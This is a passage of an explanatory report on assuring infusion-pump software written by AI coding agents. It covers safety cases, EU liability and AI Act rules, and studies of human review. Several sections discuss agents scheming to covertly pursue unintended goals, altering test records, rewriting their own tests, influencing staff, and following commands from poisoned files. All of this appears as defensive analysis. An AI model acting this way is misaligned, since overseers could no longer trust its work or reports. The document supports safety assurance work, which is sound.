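| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
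| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students could score 50% on the second question by guessing, so those in the agent group barely recognised their own code. But the two groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change, the skill a safety reviewer needs most. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that the agent group still understood how the website behaved. The study is therefore better evidence that people lose familiarity with the code than that they lose the ability to predict what it will do.

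The agent group built a more accurate game at first, but had no clear advantage when adding features later. Their weaker understanding roughly cancelled out the benefit of their better starting code.

The study also gives some evidence of over-reliance. Students could accept an agent's edits by typing the next request, and the six who did so averaged 62% on the comprehension questions. The 20 who clicked "Accept All" averaged 66%, and the seven who accepted files one at a time averaged 78%. Some students appear in more than one of these groups. The file-by-file reviewers also knew more about web programming beforehand, so their care may not explain the whole difference. Their average was still below the chatbot group's, which was about 84%. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

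With the agent, students with weak and strong backgrounds wrote about equally accurate code, although the stronger students understood it better. A manufacturer therefore cannot use the work someone produces with an agent to judge whether they are fit to review pump software. Students' ratings of their own understanding matched their scores fairly well, so asking reviewers whether they understood a change is worthwhile. However, an engineer with a deadline has more reason than a student to say yes, and a short test of understanding would be harder to fake.

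The participants were students building a small game with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and they didn't know they would be questioned afterwards. An engineer who expects to be held responsible for a class C device may read more carefully. There is less evidence from industry. The AUMOVIO pilot, for example, reported developers' opinions of an assistant rather than how well they understood its code.

### A healthcare platform built without reading the code

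Ferris and Bonilla studied a case in which a person with no formal training in software engineering directed agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice now uses for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. This operator could not have built the platform alone. The researchers interviewed the operator twice, in June and August 2026, and checked the answers against six months of project records where they could.

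Since the operator could not review the code line by line, control depended on other steps:

- **Before coding:** the operator described each feature and approved or revised the agent's plan. At the start of every session, the agent reread a rulebook that included lessons from earlier faults, once the operator had approved them.
- **Before release:** the change went through the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the development conversation. The operator then tried it on a private copy of the platform.
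- **At release:** nothing reached the live platform without the operator's explicit approval. File permissions and the system's design kept the agents away from live data.
- **Outside the normal cycle:** new agents audited wider parts of the system. For hard decisions, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered the same question separately, and the operator chose.

The private copy worked well for anything the operator could see, such as a page that behaved wrongly. When the operator confirmed a fault, the agent fixed it, searched for similar ones and often added a test. The operator told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes", and the project recreated faults to make sure the tests failed.

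Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with four outside security references, including the US health privacy rules. The existing checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%. This is respectable for checks that grew out of the project's own incidents and reviews, but the references are public, so the models may have learned them in training. Covering a listed item also does not show that the platform is secure.

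The controls failed mostly where the operator had to rely on reports from software. Some backup monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report left checks that returned no result out of its pass rate. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified long-running work as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

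The pump's limits checker could fail the same way as the pass-rate report. If it crashed on the fentanyl row and left that row out, it might report that 199 of 199 limits matched. The approver would have to know there should be 200 to notice the omission. For every check, the approver also needs to know whether it measures the outcome or only a sign of it, whether it actually ran, and what it can do on its own if its result is wrong.

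The case covers one operator and one platform, with no comparison group, so it cannot show that these controls led to fewer faults than ordinary development would have. The operator also helped create the platform and its controls, which may have made the account too favourable. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the coding agent. Ferris and Bonilla did not assess whether the platform complied with the law. Because the platform handled scheduling and payroll, the case also does not show that someone without software training could safely direct work on a drug pump, where a hidden fault can kill a patient before anyone notices it.

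### Where people should spend their effort

Of the usual options, only reading every line can reveal a problem nobody thought to specify or test, such as an extra button that repeats a dose. It also meets rules that require a person to review the code. However, it takes hours and does not expose a mistaken plan, such as the one behind the fentanyl error.

Ferris and Bonilla cite a precedent for reading less code. When the programming language FORTRAN replaced handwritten machine code in the 1950s, checking every generated instruction became less practical, and engineers turned to test suites, proofs and comparisons between compilers. They acknowledge the analogy is limited, because a compiler doesn't guess what its user wants or rewrite its own tests.

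People could concentrate on requirements and specifications instead of the code. These are much shorter, and an error in them can pass every later check. In *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026), a 12-week case study, a developer deliberately inspected almost none of the code Claude wrote, and instead set product goals and rules for the agents and their changes. But correct requirements help only if the code is reliably checked against them, which requires good tests, proofs or qualified checkers.

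Sampling by risk means reading the changes most likely to cause harm and only some of the others. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes, one of them is dangerous, and people have time to read 100. A random sample has a 10% chance of including the dangerous one. If a tool shows that 40 changes affect the limits, the alarm or the motor, people can read all of those and a random 60 of the other 960. They will read the dangerous change if it is among the 40, but have only about a 6% chance of reading it otherwise. The method therefore depends on sorting the changes accurately, and the coding agent should not do the sorting.

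A person can also approve the evidence without reading the code, as the healthcare operator did. This takes the least time and may be the only practical option for very large changes. It is also the easiest to turn into a formality, because a list of passed checks looks the same whether or not the checks worked.

Each option needs different people, and they need the power to act on what they find.

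| Where people spend their effort | Competence needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every line | The programming language and the pump's hazards | To reject any change |
| Requirements and specifications | Clinical pharmacy and safety engineering | To correct a requirement and stop work based on the old one |
| A sample chosen by risk | Hazard analysis, and enough programming to read the sample | To reclassify a change and enlarge the sample |
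| Evidence | What each test, proof and reviewing agent can detect | To withhold the release and demand new evidence |

The pump maker can have people review the requirements, the code and the evidence. At a minute per row, a pharmacist and an engineer could check 200 limits and their units against the requirements in under three and a half hours. Two people could each read 300 lines of code in an hour and a half. One named person could then approve the evidence. Skipping any of these steps would save very little time on a change this small. For a change of 800,000 lines, the pump maker would have to rely mainly on requirements and evidence, which is a good reason not to put such a change into a pump.

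### Who pays when a fault injures a patient

An agent cannot be sued or fined, so responsibility falls on people and companies. The manufacturer's duties to validate its software, seek approval for changes and report corrections stay the same whoever wrote the code. The main EU law on compensation for injured patients is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market from that date. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products.

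The new Directive expressly counts software as a product. According to a recital, this includes software that runs in the cloud, but not "the mere source code". The law firm Covington (2025) expects the new rules to lead to more claims.

To hold the manufacturer liable, an injured patient must prove that the pump was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A record that a qualified engineer approved the change is therefore no defence in itself. A pump that accepts a thousand times the intended fentanyl limit would almost certainly count as defective, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so.

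Several other provisions matter for software written by agents:

- **Records.** If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the agents' instructions and the approval records. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.
- **Complexity.** The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.
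- **Updates.** A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot do so if the defect came from a software update within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.
- **Undiscoverable defects.** A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The test is objective, so it would not help to show that reviewers were too busy to read the code. A comparison with the pharmacists' list would have exposed the fentanyl error.
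- **Other people's mistakes.** The nurse who typed 500 instead of 50.0 also contributed to the overdose, but a third party's act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.

It is less clear which directive applies if a manufacturer sold a pump in 2025 and updates it in 2027. The pump went on the market under the old rules, but a patient could argue that the update is a new product or substantially modifies the pump.

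The company that supplied the coding agent is harder to hold liable. The Directive covers makers of defective components, but a component must be integrated into the product or connected to it, and the agent stays with the manufacturer. A patient could try to argue that the agent was itself a defective product, but would then have to trace the injury back through the manufacturer's own tests and approvals. The Directive does not mention coding agents, so courts would have to settle the question.

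The manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient. Its contract with the agent's supplier will probably determine whether it can recover the money from the supplier, because the Directive's right of recourse applies only against companies that are also liable to the patient. A pump maker should therefore check how the contract limits the supplier's liability before relying on the agent.

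A hospital can take on the manufacturer's liability too. If it used its own agents to substantially modify the pump without the manufacturer's consent and then put the pump back into service, the law would treat the hospital as a manufacturer.

The Directive compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a company's own losses. If a faulty update stopped card payments for a day, most claims against the bank or its supplier would have to be based on contracts or other national law.

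### Whether the EU AI Act covers a coding agent

A coding agent fits the AI Act's broad definition of an AI system, but the Act's strictest requirements apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. It can also have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes safety components of critical infrastructure but not writing software.

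A coding agent probably isn't a safety component of the pump, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a safety component as an AI system that is, or is intended to be, part of the regulated product. The strongest counterargument is that the definition includes components whose failure endangers health, as a coding agent's mistake can, but the agent would still have to be a component. The guidelines' chapter on regulated products does not mention development tools, and the final version may differ.

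The pump's limit check is ordinary code, so it is not an AI system either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that not every software application or automated decision-making system falls under the Act.

The answer could change if an agent kept working after release. Under the draft guidelines, an AI system supplied as a remote service can be high-risk. An agent that monitored infusions and stopped a pump when the rate looked dangerous would perform a safety function, so it could be high-risk even if it ran on the manufacturer's computers.

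In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component, because lawmakers thought the old wording could make too many systems high-risk. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of activities such as automation or quality control no longer count as safety components. An agent that supervises pumps would probably not qualify for this exception, since a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety.

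Some duties already apply to companies that make or use coding agents. A pump maker that uses one is a "deployer" as defined in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, but the amended text does not require it to guarantee a particular level. The model's vendor has separate duties as a provider of general-purpose AI, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the dates for them. The European Union also used the July Digital Omnibus amendments to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

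| Rules | Date they apply | Who they would affect in the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025, amended in July 2026 | The pump maker, as a user of coding agents |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | The model's vendor |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Probably nobody |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | The provider of any AI that controls or supervises the pump |

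Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A manufacturer whose agents regularly redesign the AI inside a product could therefore lose that exemption with a single update.

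## The safety case for an agent team's work

Whoever approves the pump change may have a proof, test results, review notes, build records and a checker's report. Each covers part of the risk, and someone has to judge whether together they justify installing the update. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that judgement so that others can challenge it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) names the FDA among the regulators that now promote it. The agency's 2014 guidance on infusion pumps recommended submitting a safety case.

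### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "every limit in this build matches the pharmacists' signed list". Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a report of 200 matching rows. The argument is the rule that connects them, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. In this example, the argument is that the checker reads the finished build and compares the value and unit in every row, so 200 matches mean the table is right.

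A defeater is a reason a claim may fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, for example a test pump that accepts 500 micrograms of fentanyl an hour. An undercutting defeater breaks the connection between the evidence and the claim, for example if the checker's report describes last week's build. The manufacturer has to fix the pump after a rebutting defeater, but after an undercutting one the pump may be fine and the manufacturer needs better evidence.

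Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most widely used graphical form, draws a safety case as a tree. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold the strategies for breaking a claim into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom hold the evidence. Other symbols mark context and assumptions, and a small hollow diamond marks an unfinished branch. An extension to the standard adds defeaters. The diagram makes missing branches easy to see, but a correctly drawn tree can still contain false claims.

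Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, is stricter about the reasoning. Wherever several smaller claims support a larger one, the author must add a side-claim explaining why they are enough. Assessors then check that the logic holds and the evidence exists, search for defeaters, and decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

### How a safety case differs from a checklist

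A checklist records that people completed certain activities. In the fentanyl example, a manufacturer could truthfully tick "code reviewed", "all tests passed" and "full coverage achieved", and still ship a limit a thousand times too high. To write a safety case, the manufacturer would have to claim that the limits match what the pharmacists approved, and then find evidence for that claim other than tests written from the planner's document.

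Checklists have advantages too. They are quick to use, an assessor can compare two companies' lists directly, and an incomplete item is hard to explain away. A safety case allows more freedom in how to argue for safety, which also leaves room for bad arguments. The pump maker would therefore still complete the activities in IEC 62304 and use the records as evidence in its safety case.

### A compact safety case for the pump

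The top claim might be that the updated pump is acceptably safe for giving the 200 listed drugs on the hospital's wards. It rests on five smaller claims, each shown with one defeater.

| Claim | Main evidence | Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirements.** The written limits are safe for these patients | A pharmacist and an engineer compared every row with the signed list | The signed list itself has a wrong unit | A second pharmacist works out limits for the most dangerous drugs from published dosing references, without seeing the list, and the two sets agree |
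| **Code.** This build refuses any rate above the limit in its table and sounds the alarm | A proof of the comparison, and tests on a real pump | The proof assumes that the keypad software passes on what the nurse typed | Tests that type rates on the real keypad, including decimal points, and compare them with the rates the limit check receives |
| **Checking tools.** The checker would have reported any mismatch between the list and the build | The checker's qualification record and its report | The checker crashed on one row and left it out | The list, build and report all contain 200 rows, and the checker finds a wrong unit planted in each row in turn |
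| **Release.** Every pump runs the build that people assessed | A signed build record and the installation log | The releaser recorded a partial installation as complete | Each pump reports the build it is running, and staff compare the answers with the hospital's equipment list |
| **Monitoring.** A nurse will quickly learn of any infusion above its approved limit | Tests of the monitor's warning | The monitor reads its limits from the pump's own table, so both are wrong together | Engineers load a wrong limit into a test pump, and the monitor still warns in time |

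None of these claims depends on an agent's report of its own work or on any particular model being reliable. The code and release claims would still be true despite the planner's mistake, because the pump would correctly enforce the number in its table. Checking the requirements claim would reveal the mistake, because the only acceptable comparison there is with the pharmacists' list.

The side-claim that these five claims are enough also needs a defeater. If the limits are right, the software enforces them and every pump has that software, a nurse cannot start an infusion above its limit. But a patient could still receive an overdose if someone loaded a syringe of the wrong concentration or if the motor ran too fast. The manufacturer could add claims about syringes and motors, or narrow the top claim to say that the update enforces the new limits and makes nothing else more dangerous. With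 the narrower claim, it would rely on the approved pump's existing safety case for the rest, and use the change impact analysis as evidence that the update does not affect those parts.

Some doubt will remain. For example, both pharmacists might consult a reference book with the same misprint. The manufacturer should record that doubt and explain why it accepts it, because a later incident may show that the decision was wrong.

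### A trial at a fictional robotics company

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to a similar problem. In its example, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people in places such as car factories, and wants to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product code. Four people spent 12 weeks building the case and playing the roles of safety expert and decision-maker.

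Their top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. They allot half of that risk to human malice and split the rest equally between mistakes by the agent and "scheming", in which the agent covertly pursues a goal the company does not intend. They developed only the scheming branch and left malice and mistakes to separate safety cases that they did not write. The pump maker most needs help with mistakes such as the fentanyl error, which their safety case does not analyze.

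Within the scheming branch, the team separated harm through product code from harm the agent could cause by acting on the company's systems, such as its finances or contracts. The two need different safeguards. A physical limit on a robot's arm works however bad the code is, but it doesn't stop an agent from altering a test record. The same would be true of the pump's separate flow limiter.

The team allows 1 in 40,000 for all scheming but claims the same figure for product code alone, leaving nothing for other harm. It acknowledges that it had not yet divided the allowance and that nobody had derived the original 1 in 10,000.

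The most useful part for a pump maker is how Barrett and colleagues protect the integrity of the evidence. They propose that anything the agent writes while coding, including tests, comments and trace links, should not count as evidence until someone confirms it independently. They also exclude the agent from the safety case and the review process. A tool the agent helped build does not count as an independent check. The company would keep a register of agent-written items and the check that confirms each one. For the pump, the register might list a trace link beside a test run in which engineers deliberately broke the linked function and saw the test fail.

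This rule is harder to follow than it looks because, as the team points out, agent-written tests are both part of the agent's output and evidence about its code. The agent's exclusion from the safety case was also still only a policy, with no technical barrier to enforce it.

The search for defeaters changed the case. RobotCorp had inherited from an earlier safety case the assumption that oversight good enough for human employees would be good enough for an agent. No measurement could confirm or refute this, so the team replaced it with a claim about the share of planted harmful changes that the checks would catch. The search also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on controls and evidence.

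### Testing the decision-maker's understanding

A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its authors understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that it no longer is when people work under time pressure and AI can produce the documents. They therefore want the decision-maker to make a separate claim, "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D", and to support it with evidence.

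The claim covers the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and the choice of that decision over the alternatives. For each, the decision-maker should be able to explain it, reason about it, predict how it would respond to a change, challenge it and revise it. Some of the proposed tests would transfer easily to the pump:

- The approver explains the argument to a colleague who has never seen it. The colleague must then be able to restate it.
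- An expert changes one fact, for example by supposing that the checker skips rows. The approver writes down which claims would fail before seeing the expert's answer.
- An expert plants an error in a copy of the safety case, and the approver tries to find it.

An approver who cannot follow the proof may rely on a specialist, but must say why that trust is justified. The approver also lists what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. They may not need to know how the proof tool works internally, but not knowing which unit the proof uses is a reason to withhold approval.

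Nobody took these tests, so there is no evidence yet that they distinguish people who understand a case from people who have only read it. The team did build the argument and list 18 defeaters. It also compared the case with British guidance on malicious employees and found that the case had left out the possibility of an agent influencing staff. But most of the evidence for the new controls is marked "to be gathered", and the case was too immature for the team to assess its confidence in it. The trial is good evidence that the method exposes gaps. Testing whether it leads to safer decisions would require a real company and a real release.

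### Evidence that model developers do not supply

RobotCorp first hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case for the model. The argument in that case was that the model could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm. Reviewers took severe harm to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. The case also assumed oversight inside Google that customers do not receive with the model. Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply component safety cases instead, much as makers of IEC 61508 components supply safety manuals. These would state the conditions under which a claim holds, describe known ways the model fails, and tie every test result to an exact version.

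Developers publish arguments about safety, such as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which makes eight claims about the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

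The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples, missing from the public version, that led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer with only the public version would therefore have had too favourable a picture of the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

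Wider access does not necessarily give customers more evidence. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. That helps a customer who trusts METR, but not one who has to show an assessor the evidence itself.

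Even a complete report of this kind would omit much of what the pump maker needs, because these reports cover catastrophic harm from a model's misbehaviour, not how often a particular version copies a number without its unit. The pump maker can run its own trials to estimate such error rates, though statistics limit what those trials can show. It can also avoid needing the rates by verifying the output and making no claim about the model, as in the five claims above.

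### Combining guarantees across layers

If the manufacturer is 99% sure of each of five claims, it can be at least 95% sure that all five are true, because the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the chances that each is false. This holds whether or not the claims are independent. By the same calculation, to be 99.9% sure of all five, it would need to be 99.98% sure of each.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) applies this arithmetic to agents at work. Its premise is that no single check can establish that an agent's action is safe, because the necessary facts become available at different times. In the paper's example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms. Software can check the plan against the rules before the robot moves, but only sensors can reveal that one room is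 closed for a procedure, and only monitoring during the journey can stop the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

Each layer has a contract. If its assumption holds, it guarantees a result with a stated probability, and that result supplies the next layer's assumption. For the pump, the layers might be that the update matches the approved request, that each pump is idle when the update arrives, and that flow stays within its limit during an infusion. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the three guarantees,

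P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If three guarantees each have a 99.9% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is at least 99.7%. A more exact figure comes from multiplying the chance that the first holds by the chance that the second holds when the first does, and then by the chance that the third holds when the first two do.

Every layer's guarantee must hold, whereas with back-ups one success is enough. Failures that occur together therefore reduce the total less than failures spread over separate occasions. The effect is the opposite for two reviewers who miss the same faults. Because the formula requires every guarantee to hold, it also leaves out the flow limiter's ability to catch errors from earlier layers, so it may be too pessimistic for the pump.

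One of the proposal's other formulas can overstate the chance of safety, so it isn't a guaranteed minimum. It takes the simple bound and adds, for each pair of layers, the chance that both fail together. Suppose all three layers fail together once in 100 uses and never fail otherwise. The true chance of safety is 99%, but the formula gives 100%. The mistake matters most when every layer relies on the same model, because all three could then plausibly fail together.

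Bensalem and colleagues describe several problems that they have not solved:

- **Estimating the probabilities.** Each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones, so ordinary statistical bounds for independent trials do not apply. Uncertainty also grows as more layers combine.
- **Change over time.** A new model requires fresh estimates. They would like guarantees to weaken gradually as conditions drift from those tested, but this requires a way to measure how far one plan differs in meaning from another.
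- **Teams.** The framework covers one agent. None of its layers checks messages between agents, so one agent's false statement can mislead another without any instruction looking suspicious.

A further proposed layer would trace every instruction back to a human with the authority to give it. On the pump team, this might catch a command that came from a poisoned file, but it would miss the missing microgram note, because the planner had proper authority and made a mistake. Until someone solves the estimation problem, the manufacturer can use the formulas to organise its claims, but not to produce a number it could defend to an assessor.

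### The Abstraction Layer for aviation software

An aircraft supplier that uses an agent team might have good evidence that does not match the objectives of DO-178C. The FAA and EASA accept DO-178C as one way to comply with their rules, but not the only one. In 2019 they set up a task force to work out how to judge alternatives. The task force produced the "Abstraction Layer", a set of 20 criteria for software and electronic hardware in EASA and FAA's *Criteria for accepting alternative standards* (2023).

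The task force took each process in the existing standards and identified what people do, what this achieves and why it matters. Every criterion therefore has a rationale, which DO-178C seldom provides, and detailed items graded from level A to level D. A supplier could use these as the upper claims of a safety case and attach its own evidence.

| Criterion | What it calls for | What an agent team's process would have to show |
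|---|---|---|
| Plan definition | Consistent results whichever team member applies the process | Fixed model versions, instructions and permissions, and acceptable results over repeated runs |
| Coordinate emerging functionality | Safety assessors agree to any function that arises during development | A list of every gap that agents filled by themselves, with a person's decision on each |
| Detect unintended function | A defined method for finding parts of the software that requirement-based tests miss, with every gap explained or fixed | Coverage results, and a reason from a person for each untested part |
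| Tools | Qualification, or an independent check that would detect the tool's errors | The same choice that tool qualification rules already give |

The criteria leave little room for agents to check their own work. They describe independence as a protection against errors when the same "person or tool" performs a step and checks it, and copies of one model would hardly count as independent.

However, a company cannot submit its own private process for approval. EASA and FAA's *How to consider the Abstraction Layer within the current regulatory framework* (2024) limits the approach to public standards and methodologies, and the authorities do not plan to use it to certify a particular product, because different teams might reach inconsistent results. Industry bodies would nominate a published method for agent-based development. A working group would compare it with the criteria and list the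 gaps, then companies would try it in example or pilot projects. The authorities would consider formal recognition only after further pilots. The task force tested the assessment step on the car standard ISO 26262 and called the experience very successful. However, ISO 26262 is a mature standard, and no comparable one exists for agent teams.

The criteria also exclude artificial intelligence and machine learning, for which EASA and FAA expect to need new methods of "learning assurance". That phrase suggests that the exclusion covers AI inside the aircraft rather than an agent that writes ordinary code, but an authority could read it more broadly. For now, a supplier can use the criteria to organise its argument and find weak points, without expecting them to carry formal weight.

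### Confirmation bias

People who write a safety case want to release the product, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and stop when they have enough. Feakins and colleagues discuss a version of this objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

They reply that this describes safety cases done badly, written at the end to justify a decision already made. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". A proper case begins with a list of hazards, before anyone writes code, and people keep revising the case until the product leaves service. To judge whether an aircraft is safe, engineers rely on decisions made throughout its design to prevent particular accidents, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

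That reply describes good practice, but it doesn't show that a company with a deadline will follow it. Defeaters help only if somebody has a reason to look for them. The pump maker could give the job of finding them to engineers who gain nothing from the release, and hold the release while any defeater about the limits remains open.

Self-criticism has limits even among people who know about the bias. Barrett and colleagues provide prompts for spotting a case that looks coherent because it omits awkward facts or draws the system boundary too narrowly. They applied these prompts to RobotCorp and found no such problem, although they had moved mistakes and malice into two other cases that did not exist. They disclosed this as a limitation of the project. In a real company, an outside reviewer might have asked to see the other two cases before accepting this one.

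### Safety cases written and reviewed by AI

An agent can write a complete safety case in minutes, with a plausible argument for every claim, and could do so as easily for the pump with the wrong fentanyl limit as for the correct one. The manufacturer can test for this by having the agent write a new case using evidence from a deliberately faulty build. If the agent argues for safety just as confidently in the new case as in the old one, neither is worth much as evidence. An agent could still help by drafting the structure and finding documents, as long as people open the evidence behind each claim and check that it belongs to the right build.

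Human reviewers also need help with long safety cases. Yu and colleagues cite one for air traffic control that has more than 500 pages and nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers of such cases can spend so long finding the argument that they comment mainly on its presentation. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules and asked four language models to apply them to cases from health care, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did best. All four models were useful assistants, but some of their comments were invented or too general to act on, so the researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

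Newer models would probably do better than those four. But the study scored reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, which do not measure what share of a case's real flaws the reviewer found.

Human judgement is not a reliable standard either. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used 171 defeaters that a language model had written for two real safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had scored how well each defeater identified what was wrong, where, and why. Their agreement was poor, with Cohen's kappa between −0.02 and 0.44. They agreed on the "why" score for 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

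Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program on defeaters that both experts had scored alike. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. That is a good result for sorting a long list, but the training data left out the disputed examples, which are likely to be the hardest. A defeater's score reflects how specific and reasonable it sounds, so a well-written description of a fault the pump does not have could still rate highly.

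AI developers already use models this way. Anthropic's August risk assessment, for example, includes a review by Claude. Such a review may raise an objection that people missed, but it only weakly supports the conclusion, because the assessment is about Claude models and Anthropic commissioned the review.

For the pump, agents are better suited to raising defeaters than to dismissing them, because a false defeater takes an engineer some time to read, while wrongly dismissing a real one could leave a fatal limit in place. The manufacturer could measure how well its agents raise defeaters by planting known flaws in copies of the safety case, such as a test report from an older build or a checker's report with 199 rows, and counting how many the agents and the human reviewers each find.
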